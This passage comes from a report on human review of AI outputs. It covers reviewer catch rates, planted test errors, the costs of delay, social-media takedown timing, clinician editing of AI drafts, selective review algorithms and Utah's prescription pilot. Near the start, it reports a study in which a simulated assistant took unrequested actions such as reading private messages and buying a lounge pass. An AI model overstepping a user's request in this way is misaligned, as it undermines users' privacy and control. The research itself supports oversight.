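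In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested actions and about 6% of the actions that the task required, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Some unrequested actions were acceptable to most of them, since 30 of the 34 allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight.

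The table puts the experiments in order of how common the faults were.

| Experiment | Share of items that were faulty | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding commands | One per session | 14% |
| Biro and colleagues, patient messages, per PC Med Project | 22% | 33% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects in code | 33%, plus 33% with visible failures | 39% |
| Yan, everyday actions | 39% | 60% |
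| Hossain and colleagues, agent requests | 50% | 45–76%, depending on the screen |

Reviewers generally catch a larger share of faults in experiments where faults are more common, as the research on rare targets would predict. The experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and stakes, so this pattern is weak evidence by itself. But most of them contain far more faults than a well-made AI system would produce, so their catch rates are probably higher than those in everyday review.

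### Disagreement about what counts as an error

Reviewers sometimes disagree about whether an output is faulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, collects several examples. Ten clinicians judged whether an automated checker's warnings were genuine, and their agreement score was 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In another study, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of notes, and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

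The definition of an error can matter as much as the reviewer. When one team ran the same automated checker on 100 notes with two different definitions, the share of faulty notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. Operators therefore have to decide what counts as an error before they measure how often reviewers catch one. Experiments with planted errors mostly avoid this problem by using clear mistakes, so they may overstate how well reviewers would do on doubtful cases.

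Content moderators have the same difficulty, as the dispute among Wikipedia's reviewers over vandalism and quality showed. We can't tell from the EU figures on appeals how often two moderators agree, because programs made many of the original decisions. A company could measure this by giving two moderators the same sample of items without telling either what the other decided. If they often disagree, clearer rules may help more than asking moderators to concentrate harder.

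### Reviewers who know the source

A reviewer has to know what belongs in a summary to notice that something is missing. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the physicians in Biro's experiment caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, while clinicians in another study, who had the source document beside the AI's text, caught 50.4%. The tasks were different, so access to the source may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is consistent with the finding by Hossain and colleagues that people catch more when the screen shows more of the evidence.

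Clinicians who had the source in front of them still missed half of the omissions. Reviewers who wrote the source themselves, like the reporters at Bergens Tidende, should do better, but the newspaper's low error count does not come from a test with planted errors.

Teaching reviewers about AI seems less dependable than choosing reviewers who know the subject. In a trial Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that explaining the system's reasoning and making users feel accountable could reduce automation bias, but his experiment tested neither idea.

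### Planted test errors

An operator can plant known errors among the real outputs, tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them, and remove any missed ones before release. This measures the catch rate and makes errors seem less rare to reviewers.

Epping and colleagues tested the effect with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images were test items with known answers, and users got feedback only on these. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of test items showing cancerous cells from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

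The researchers also used the test items to correct people's answers. They asked some users for the probability that a cell was cancerous, used the test items to estimate how far their answers were typically off, and adjusted their other answers to match. The combined adjusted answers of nine people missed about 9% of cancerous cells, with a false alarm rate of about 3%, while nine plain yes-or-no answers combined missed 28%. Both miss rates come from the condition in which 20% of the test items were cancerous. Having nine clinicians read each message would be impractical for a hospital, but it could ask one clinician how confident they are and compare those answers with their results on planted errors.

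Test items take up reviewers' time. If a third of all items are tests, a team must check 150 items to review 100 real ones. But an occasional planted error may not be enough, because its effect seems to fade quickly. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

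The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones, because a reviewer who learns to look for misspelled drug names may still overlook the child with ketoacidosis.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses, provided they judge the output independently and either can block it. If each misses 40% of faulty outputs and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Usually, though, some faults are hard for everyone. If each reviewer misses a share m, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

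m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 0.4 and r at 0.5, this is 0.16 + 0.12, or 28%. The second reviewer then catches 30% of the faults the first one missed, instead of the 60% they would catch if r were 0. Either way, adding the second reviewer doubles the reviewing work and gives sound outputs a second chance of being wrongly rejected.

Anthropic's experiment shows how little a weak reviewer can add to an automated check. Testers blocked 15% of the 937 commands that the check also blocked, but only 5% of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed. Using both would have let through 110 of those commands instead of 116. Even if the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, about 100 would have got through.

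A majority vote can miss more errors than a single reviewer. If three reviewers each miss 60% of faults independently, a majority vote misses 65%, because each reviewer is more likely to miss a fault than to catch it. Blocking an output when any one of them objects reduces the misses to 22% but causes more false rejections. In Epping and colleagues' data, when 10% of the cells were cancerous, a majority vote of seven students missed more of the cancerous cells than a single student did on average.

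### Fewer, larger decisions

Asking people for fewer approvals doesn't always improve review, even though the decline over a session and the closer attention to plans both suggest it would. In Yan's experiment, one group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could allow each kind, forbid it, or have the assistant ask every time. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who were asked to approve every action.

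The rules themselves allowed few of the unrequested actions that went ahead. People had approved 133 of the 148 when the assistant asked. Those who wrote rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who had to decide on every action. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't confirm this. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later and without random assignment.

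Another group saw only the ten actions that a model flagged as doubtful, including all seven unrequested ones. They still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, so people did not become strict even when most of the prompts they saw deserved a refusal. However, each session had at most 18 prompts, and Anthropic's testers performed worst after 50. Showing people fewer prompts might help more over a full working day.

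Reviewers can also miss details when they approve larger decisions. A user who approves a plan to "clean up old files" has not seen which files the agent will delete, and the agent may depart from the plan. An operator could ask the user to approve the plan, then to approve the list of files before the agent deletes them.

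## What waiting and checking cost

Human review would have drawbacks even if reviewers caught every error. Outputs can lose value while they wait, reviewers' time costs money, and some sound outputs never reach anyone. Live output avoids these problems, but its errors do harm until somebody finds and corrects them. Reducing one problem often makes another worse. A hospital that hires more clinicians to shorten the review queue pays more in wages, and one that tells its clinicians to read faster will probably let more errors through.

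### How value falls with delay

Some outputs are worthless after a deadline, some lose value steadily, and some can wait for days with almost no loss. The figures below for the flood warning and the letter are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose an AI system drafts a flood warning 30 minutes before the water arrives, and people need 20 minutes to leave. The warning is fully useful for ten minutes and nearly useless after that. If it joins the queue for ten reviewers who receive 190 items an hour, it waits five minutes on average and takes three to review, so the average warning goes out with two minutes to spare. But waits vary, and by the same queueing model more than a quarter of warnings would miss the deadline. When the deadline is hard, the operator needs to know what share of outputs will be late, because the average wait is a poor guide.

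News loses value more steadily. If an output's value halves every *h* hours, then after *t* hours it is worth:

starting value × 2^(−t/h)

*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of *h*. In the study, the median public Facebook post by a news provider took three hours to collect half of its likes, comments and shares, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). With a half-life of three hours, an AI summary of a news story loses 4% of its value if review takes ten minutes, 21% if it takes an hour, and half if it takes three.

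This probably overstates the loss for many stories. The three hours are counted from posting, so they measure how quickly readers finish with a post, not how quickly they lose interest in one that has yet to appear. A newspaper that delays reporting an election result loses readers to its rivals, but it may lose none by delaying an exclusive interview. The remaining engagement predicted by the formula also falls too fast after the first day. It is almost zero after 48 hours, when the Facebook posts still had about a sixth of their engagement to come.

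A letter confirming an appointment six weeks away loses very little value by waiting. If it loses 1% of its value a day, it loses as much in a full day in the queue as the news summary loses in under three minutes. But it must arrive before the appointment to be of any use.

The table shows how much value each output keeps.

| Output | After 5 minutes | After an hour | After a day |
|---|---|---|---|
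| Flood warning with a ten-minute deadline | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| News summary with a three-hour half-life | 98% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Appointment letter that loses 1% a day | 100% | 100% | 99% |

An operator can use such curves to work out how much to spend on a shorter queue. Suppose each of the ten reviewers costs $40 an hour. At 190 items an hour, labour costs $2.11 per item and the average wait is five minutes. If the same team receives only 160 items an hour, labour costs $2.50 per item and the average wait is 0.6 minutes. Spending the extra 39 cents to save about four minutes is worthwhile for a news summary only if the summary is worth more than about $24, and for the letter only if it is worth more than about $13,000.

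### Sound outputs that never go out

A late output loses part of its value, but a blocked one loses all of it unless somebody writes a replacement. If the reviewer who wrongly blocks 49 of 980 sound outputs were checking news summaries, and review delayed each one by ten minutes, the 931 that got through would together lose as much value as 35 whole summaries. That is less than the value lost by blocking the other 49.

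Operators can easily overlook the sound messages that review holds back, because people don't complain about a message they never knew existed. In the Facebook groups that adopted post approvals, for example, nobody knows how many of the unpublished posts were sound. Studies of posts that Facebook removed after publication give some idea of how large the problem can be. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Deleted posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules*, more than 100 native Arabic speakers reviewed 448 deleted posts about the fighting between Israel and the Palestinians in May 2021. Their judgements suggest that Facebook should have left more than half of the posts up. The reviewers looked only at deleted posts, so their judgements don't show what share of all sound posts on the subject Facebook removed.

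A policy can also suppress material that it was meant to protect. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) compares the number of posts after Facebook tightened its rules with a forecast based on earlier months. Posts fell 51% below the forecast on anti-vaccine pages and 26% below it on pro-vaccine pages. Some pro-vaccine pages may have posted less, so Facebook did not necessarily remove all of the missing posts.

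An AI operator can recover more of this loss than a social network can. If a reviewer rejects a summary, the model can write another within seconds, and a clinician who dislikes a draft reply usually writes one by hand. The loss is total only when nobody follows up.

### Harm before a correction arrives

With live output, the operator must consider how much harm an error does before post-release review catches it. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) argues that this depends on how often people see a harmful post, not how long it stays up. The argument was convenient for Facebook because some people wanted it to publish its removal times, but it is right. A harmful post seen a million times in ten minutes does more harm than one seen ten times in half an hour, and removing the first post in the eleventh minute may achieve little.

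Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled how much harm a removal prevents. In their model, each harmful post directly prompts an average of *n* more, each of those prompts *n* more, and so on. If *n* is below one, the expected total, including the original, is 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n). Removing every harmful post after a fixed delay reduces the number that each one prompts from *n* to a smaller number, *m*. The total falls to 1/(1 − m), so the share of harm avoided is:

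(n − m)/(1 − m)

The *content half-life* is the time a post takes to prompt half of its direct follow-ups. Suppose a platform removes each harmful post at that point, so that *m* is half of *n*. If *n* is 0.75, the expected total falls by 60%, from 4 posts to 1.6. If *n* is 0.44, it falls by 28%, from about 1.8 to 1.3. Removal therefore reduces the total more for material that spreads easily, because each post removed would have started a longer chain.

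Schneider and Rizoiu took those two values of *n* from Twitter posts in the second half of 2022. Posts with the hashtag #climatescam, which disputed climate change, typically had an *n* of 0.75 and a half-life of 7.5 minutes. Posts with #americafirst, on nationalist politics, had an *n* of 0.44 and a half-life of 14 minutes. Removing harmful posts after 24 hours would prevent an estimated 29% of the harm from #climatescam posts and 13% from #americafirst posts.

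In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, removing a #climatescam post after 24 hours still has some benefit, even though that is nearly 200 half-lives. They use a power law, in which interest drops quickly at first and then fades very slowly. By their formula, about 14% of the direct follow-ups to a typical #climatescam post come after the first day. The estimated benefit of such a late removal depends almost entirely on this slow fade, and there would be none if interest halved every 7.5 minutes. They also assume that harmful posts spread in the same way as other posts on the topic.

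Half-lives vary widely between platforms. Schneider and Rizoiu quote estimates of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. A moderator who takes a day to act is therefore very late on Facebook but early on YouTube.

Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied posts removed from the Facebook pages of 2,551 American news publishers around the time of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They estimated the engagement each removal prevented from how engagement usually built up on surviving posts from the same page, counting whatever would normally have come after the removal. Where a page had too few viral posts to show a pattern, they used the average for viral posts on all pages.

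In the three weeks before the events of January, the median removed post was still up 21 hours after publication. Posts on these pages drew 90% of their engagement within 30 hours, so most of the engagement had already happened by then. The removals prevented an estimated 21% of the engagement that the posts would have drawn. Just 61 viral posts, out of 3,843 removed, accounted for 45% of the engagement before removal, so removing those few sooner would have prevented much more. On 12 January, Facebook began removing many older posts. In this period, removals more than 30 hours after publication prevented only 0.6% of the expected engagement.

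Goldstein and colleagues checked each post only once a day, so some posts stayed up longer than their data showed, and the removals may have prevented even less than they estimated. They could also have missed posts that Facebook removed within hours, and they couldn't see any that it blocked before publication. Their figures are therefore a better measure of late removals than of Facebook's moderation as a whole.

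Later work with more frequent checks produced similar results. In the summer of 2023, Laura Edelson and colleagues checked English-language pages every six hours and Ukrainian and Russian pages every two hours, and estimated that removals prevented 24–30% of engagement. Most of the removed posts were spam. Edelson told Northeastern University that the problem is the mismatch between slow moderation and a fast feed, not necessarily either one alone.

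Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about removal within a day. In *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*, they simulated illegal posts spreading through a network of Twitter followers. When removal took less than about nine hours on average, it eliminated 95–100% of the illegal content. When it took a day on average, it cut views and the number of people reached by about 60%. Removal had no effect beyond 46 days.

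That 60% is far above Schneider and Rizoiu's estimates for the same delay, probably in part because removal times varied in the simulation. When removal took one day on average, about a fifth of illegal posts disappeared within six hours, whereas Schneider and Rizoiu's model leaves every post up for the full 24 hours.

Truong and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline and only requires platforms to act "expeditiously", although Schneider and Rizoiu also treat 24 hours as the limit under the Act. Any deadline would start when somebody reports the content. Platforms say they usually act within a day of a report, but Truong and colleagues estimate that half of the illegal posts that platforms eventually remove stay up for at least four days on TikTok and 198 days on YouTube. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from finding the content. Truong and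 colleagues also warn that a tight deadline can leave moderators too little time to judge whether a post is illegal.

The operator of an AI system can avoid some of that delay by logging every output and starting to check at once. A private reply doesn't spread, so the time left to correct it depends on how soon its reader acts on it. Suppose half of the patients who receive a piece of advice act on it within four hours, and half of the rest within the next four. A clinician who corrects the advice after one hour reaches 84% of them before they act, compared with 25% after eight hours. For someone following instructions in a live chat, even an hour is probably too late.

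### How long clinicians spend on AI drafts

Hospital record systems log when staff open a message and when they send the reply, so hospitals are a good place to measure how long review takes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* used such logs to follow 75 professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They started from the AI draft in 19.4% of cases. When they did, their median response time was 331 seconds, about 7% less than the 355-second median when they wrote from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

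But the software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never got a reply. The 19.4% probably refers only to messages that staff answered. If so, staff used about four of every 100 drafts and saved about a minute and a half in total. Looking at each of the other 96 drafts for one second would cancel that saving.

The Dutch hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found no significant difference in reply time. The median reply took 157 seconds when clinicians started with a blank page and 153 when they kept more than a tenth of the draft. The table breaks down these times, but the columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.

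| How the clinician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Kept more than a tenth of the draft | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Started from the draft but discarded nearly all of it | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

Clinicians who used the draft spent 14 seconds less writing but took 19 seconds longer to start, presumably because they had more to read. Their replies were also longer, with a median of 54 words instead of 34. Patients therefore got more text for about the same clinician time, though the extra length didn't necessarily make the replies better.

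The comparison of 157 with 153 seconds leaves out more than half of the drafts clinicians opened, the ones they then mostly threw away. The blank-page figure doesn't quite measure work without AI, because the screen showed these clinicians the draft before they chose to ignore it.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the Dartmouth analysis, estimated how much editing drafts would need but didn't time anyone. It used 144,000 of the 146,000 conversations to train models and tested the drafts on 700 messages. Another model compared each draft, sentence by sentence, with a reply a clinician had written, and counted how much the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply. By this measure, the best systems reduced editing by only 25–26%.

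Even when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it reduced editing by only 24%. The colleague's reply was presumably sound, so the low score mainly reflects differences in how clinicians answer the same message. In practice, a clinician may be happy to send a draft that differs from what they would have written. The score also treats additions and deletions as equal work, although writing a paragraph takes much longer than cutting one.

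Dartmouth's warning that editing may take longer than writing is an inference. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, thinks that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a draft may be better off starting over, and guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when doctors edit less than 30%. Physicians he works with say that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

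In the study, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special training or instructions did so in only 2% of drafts. This difference suggests why some drafts take so much work. When a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea, the AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. The physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. Polishing the draft would not have produced that question, so the physician had to think through the case as if there had been no draft.

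### Why the time savings differ

In both the New York and Dutch figures, staff chose when to use a draft, and they probably did so more often for messages that were easy to answer. Some of the saving in New York may therefore come from easier messages rather than from the drafts. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reduces this problem by comparing physicians who had access to drafts with colleagues who did not. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the physicians with access spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they sent longer replies.

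The time that drafts save also depends on the reviewer's job. In *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout*, Proctor, Lawton and Sinha (2025) followed 323 people in 13 specialties. Drafts saved support staff 23 seconds per message but clinicians only three. Support staff probably answer more routine questions, where a draft can be checked quickly.

Clinicians may like drafts even when the drafts save no time. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a five-week trial in which clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, but their logged reading and writing times did not change. An operator who only asks staff whether the drafts save time could therefore be misled. Less exhaustion is still a benefit, and perhaps a more important one than saving a few seconds per message.

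Drafts save much more time on longer documents. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pools 17 studies that counted the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing, and finds a clear time saving overall. The one study of inbox messages in the pool found no significant change. The pooled estimate may be too high, because the pattern of results suggests that some small studies with disappointing results were never published. The difference between messages and longer documents still makes sense, because a clinician can type a 34-word reply in little more time than it takes to read and judge a draft, while a long report takes far longer to write than to read.

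### When checking costs less than writing

Checking a draft takes less labour than doing the task by hand if:

time to check + (share of drafts that need fixing × average time to fix one) < time to do the task by hand

The left-hand side should also include time spent on drafts that nobody uses. If a usable draft saves *s* seconds and a useless one wastes *d* seconds, drafts save time overall only when more than d/(s + d) of them are usable. In the Dutch hospital, a draft that clinicians kept saved about four seconds and one they discarded wasted about 14 seconds, so more than 14/18, or 78%, of the drafts they opened would have had to be usable, but only 43% were. This is a rough estimate from medians, but the gap is large. If the reviewer earns more than the person who would otherwise do the task, the operator also has to multiply each person's time by their wage.

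Reviewers need enough time to check properly. Physicians in the experiment with planted errors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, so a short review time may mean that nobody looked closely. Wang and Wang describe a Japanese hospital where AI cut the median time to complete a rehabilitation discharge summary from 23 minutes to ten, but nine of the 11 summaries in a safety check contained at least one error that a therapist needed to verify. The therapists could spend up to 13 more minutes looking for errors in each summary and still take no longer than they did by hand, while the Dutch clinicians had only four seconds to spare.

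## Reviewing only some outputs

An operator who can't review everything, or who finds that full review costs more than it saves, can hold some outputs for review and release the rest live. Facebook has little alternative. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) reports that in spring 2023 the company had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer. Whether an output is worth holding depends on how much harm review would prevent, what review costs, and how long the queue already is.

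### A rule for one output

Let *p* be the probability that an output is faulty, *d* the catch rate, and *H* the harm a faulty output does that later correction can't undo. On average, holding the output prevents p × H × d of harm. The operator should hold it if:

p × H × d > review labour + cost of waiting + expected loss from false rejection

Suppose *p* is 2% and *H* is $500. A reviewer who earns $40 an hour spends three minutes on each output, which costs $2.00. The output loses $4 in value per hour, so the delay costs another 20 cents. Reviewers also wrongly block 5% of sound outputs, each worth $10, which adds about 50 cents. Review therefore costs about $2.70 per output.

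At a catch rate of 60%, review prevents 0.02 × $500 × 0.6 = $6.00 of harm, so it is worth doing. At 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, it prevents $1.36 of harm, half of what it costs. Review breaks even at a catch rate of 27%.

However, a reviewer who approves nearly everything after a five-second glance would cost about six cents in labour rather than $2.70, so even a 13.6% catch rate could pay for itself. Operators therefore need to measure review time and catch rate together, because the worst case is paying for three minutes of review and getting the catch rate of a glance.

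*H* excludes harm that somebody can repair later. If the fault is a $500 overcharge that the company refunds when the customer complains, the remaining harm may be $20 of annoyance and staff time, and review would prevent only 24 cents of it on average. If the system pays $500 to a stranger who disappears, *H* includes nearly all of the loss. If the operator would otherwise have a person check every output after release, checking before release adds no labour cost, so its only drawbacks are delay and false rejections.

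The rule also works with averages. A company that one very expensive mistake could bankrupt should hold more outputs than the rule recommends.

### When the queue is full

The $2.70 figure applies only when a reviewer is free. When other outputs are waiting, each output held for review also delays every one behind it. Ten reviewers who take three minutes per output together finish one every 18 seconds, so an extra output adds 18 seconds to the wait of every later one until the team clears its backlog.

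Suppose a peak has left 160 items waiting, as in the earlier example, and the team needs two hours to catch up while 120 new items arrive each hour. One extra item makes the 240 items that arrive during that time wait 72 minutes longer in total. At $4 per hour of delay, that costs $4.80, and the extra item's own 51-minute delay costs $3.40.

The table repeats the calculation for shorter backlogs, with the same arrival rate, a catch rate of 60% and *H* at $500.

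| Items already waiting | Cost of the output's own delay | Cost of delaying others | Total cost of holding it | Hold it if the fault probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.20 | $0 | $2.70 | 0.9% |
| 40 | $1.00 | $1.20 | $4.70 | 1.6% |
| 80 | $1.80 | $2.40 | $6.70 | 2.2% |
| 160 | $3.40 | $4.80 | $10.70 | 3.6% |

An output with a 2% chance of being faulty is worth holding when 40 items are waiting but not when 80 are. In this example, each waiting item adds five cents to the cost, so the operator should start releasing such outputs when the backlog reaches about 66. A fixed threshold would hold too many outputs at busy times and, at quiet times, release some that idle reviewers could have checked.

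Some outputs should wait for review however long the queue is. If *H* were $50,000, review would prevent $600 of harm on average, which is far more than the delay would cost at any backlog in the table.

### Learning what to hold

The rule needs an estimate of *p*, which the operator usually has to get from the reviewers' decisions. Lykouris and Weng model this problem for content moderation.

In their model, one post arrives in each period. The software has data on the post's type, meaning features such as whether it contains a sensitive word, but not on its true cost, which is positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is benign. The software immediately keeps or removes the post, may add it to the review queue, and later selects which waiting post a reviewer sees next. The reviewer discovers the true cost. A post that stays up while it waits is therefore live output reviewed after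 release, and one that the software takes down while it waits is in effect held.

The software can lose in three ways:

- *Idiosyncrasy loss* comes from posts that nobody reviews. Posts of the same type differ, so any decision about the whole type is wrong for some of them.
- *Delay loss* comes from congestion. While a post waits, a wrong first decision stays in force.
- *Classification loss* comes from ignorance. With too few reviewed examples, the software may keep a type that it should remove, or the reverse.

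Suppose 90% of posts of one type are benign and each is worth one unit per period to readers, while the other 10% each do five units of harm per period. Keeping them all loses an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units per post per period, and removing them all loses 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the software should keep them. If posts stay in view for 20 periods, the expected loss is 10 units for each post that nobody reviews.

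Suppose instead that every post of a type is slightly useful, worth 0.1 units. This type's average is closer to the line between keeping and removing, so a system that sends reviewers the most borderline types would choose it. But reviewing these posts never changes the decision to keep them. Lykouris and Weng criticise existing moderation systems for using fixed thresholds on average predicted harm in this way and ignoring how much posts of the same type vary.

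Their algorithm, BACID, multiplies the expected loss from leaving a post unreviewed by a fixed weight and compares the result with the number of posts of that type already waiting. It adds the post to the queue only if the weighted loss is larger, so the threshold rises with the backlog, as in the table above. When a reviewer is free, BACID picks a post from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how hard each type is to review.

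BACID assumes that the software starts with information about how costs vary within each type. In practice it has to learn this from reviewers' labels, which arrive late because posts wait in the queue first. The more posts the software sends to reviewers, the later the labels arrive. Only posts that enter the queue get labels, so if a dangerous type happened to look harmless in its first few reviews, the software could stop sending it to reviewers and never get the labels that would correct the mistake.

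A common remedy, called optimism, is to set the estimated benefit of reviewing each type of post as high as the data so far plausibly allow, so that little-known types get reviewed more often. Lykouris and Weng show that this isn't enough, because the estimate includes only the benefit of reviewing the current post, while its label can also improve the decision on every later post of the same type. Their learning version, OLBACID, therefore reserves a place in the queue for a post whose label would be especially informative, and reviewers take that post first. Only one post can hold the place at a time, so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity.

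The mathematical guarantee limits *regret*, the gap between the algorithm's average loss and that of an idealised policy with the same limited reviewers. BACID's regret grows at most in proportion to √(K × ℓ), where *K* is the number of types and *ℓ* is the longest time a post stays in view. Using only the software or only reviewers gives regret at least proportional to *ℓ*. If posts stayed in view 100 times as long, the upper limit on BACID's regret would grow tenfold, while the minimum for the simpler policies would grow a hundredfold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic policy's regret can grow more slowly than √ℓ.

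Learning adds a term of about K × ℓ/√T, where *T* is the number of periods, so running the system four times as long halves this term. The term is large when there are many types. Another version of the algorithm groups posts that take similar time to review and learns from features that different types share.

These results describe how losses grow, so a platform can't use them to predict how many harmful posts it will miss. In Lykouris and Weng's simulations, BACID did substantially better than methods that ignored congestion. But the model assumes reviewers always discover the true cost, which the experiments on catch rates contradict. If reviewers miss 40% of faults, the software learns from many wrong labels and may release similar faults. The model also assumes the costs within each type stay the same, but every few months an AI operator may replace the model that writes the outputs.

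### Ways to choose

The simplest method is a list of *fixed risk categories*. A hospital might hold every draft that mentions a dose and release every reply about parking. Staff can understand the list, auditors can check it, and it works before anyone has data on faults. It suits outputs with a very high *H*, where even a small chance of a fault justifies review. But it sends many sound outputs in the risky categories to review and misses faults elsewhere, like the one in the norovirus draft.

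Another method is to hold outputs for review when a model estimates that they are likely to be faulty. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and 16 of them are among the 200 that the model rates most likely to be faulty. At a catch rate of 60%, reviewing those 200 stops about ten faulty outputs, compared with 12 if people review all 1,000. The operator gets 80% of the benefit for a fifth of the work. The share of faulty outputs in the queue also rises from 2% to 8%, which may raise the catch rate.

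The estimates must be *calibrated*, meaning that about 2% of the outputs with an estimated fault probability of 2% are faulty. Suppose the model estimates a probability of 0.5% for a group of outputs whose true fault rate is 3%. With an empty queue, the operator would release them, although holding each one would prevent $9.00 of harm at a cost of $2.70. Estimates that are too high fill the queue with outputs that are not worth checking and delay the ones that are.

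If the scores misstate the chance that an output is faulty but still rank outputs correctly, an operator can recalibrate them. For example, if reviewers check 1,000 outputs that scored 0.5% and find 30 faulty ones, the operator can treat that score as 3% from then on. Recalibration helps much less when the ranking is wrong. A model may be most confident about fluent, plausible mistakes, which would then score lower than many correct but awkward replies.

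An operator can also *exempt proven sources* from review, as German Wikipedia does with its trusted editors. For an AI system, the source might be one model version doing one task with one set of instructions. A good record is a less reliable guide to future behaviour for a model than for a person, because an update can suddenly change how the model behaves. The exemption should end whenever the model, its instructions or its data change.

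*Random samples* prevent few faults directly. If reviewers hold a random 5% of outputs and catch 60% of the faulty ones among them, they stop only 3% of all faulty outputs. But random samples can reveal faults that nobody expected, and they provide labels for outputs that the other methods would never send to a reviewer. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the 800 with low scores include four faulty ones. Reviewing a random 5% of those 800 would turn up, on average, one faulty output for every five batches of 1,000, if reviewers caught every fault they saw.

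These methods work better together. An operator can hold all outputs in the few most dangerous categories for review, use scores to choose which of the rest to review, and send reviewers a small random sample of what would otherwise go out unchecked.

### What a clean sample can establish

If a share *p* of outputs is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. For *n* = 300 and *p* = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A reviewer who finds no faults in 300 randomly chosen outputs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. For any fault-free sample, dividing three by the sample size gives roughly this upper limit.

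The table also shows how likely each sample is to include at least one example of a disaster that happens once in 100,000 outputs.

| Outputs checked, with no faults | Fault rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.03% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 95% |

Rare disasters can matter as much as common faults. A 2% chance of $500 in harm and a 1-in-100,000 chance of $1 million in harm both cost $10 per output on average. A sample of 300 outputs would typically include six of the $500 faults, but it would almost certainly miss the disaster. The operator has to look for the disaster in other ways, such as by testing the system on dangerous cases.

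The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they catch 60%, finding none in a sample of 300 outputs shows only that the fault rate is below about 1.7%. If they catch 13.6%, the limit rises to about 7%. The sample must also resemble future outputs, so 300 easy cases are weak evidence of the fault rate on hard ones.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a staged move from full review to release without review. Doctronic, an AI health company, has built a system that renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients verify their identity, photograph the label or bottle, and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It covers 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It can't start new prescriptions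 or renew controlled substances.

The official terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
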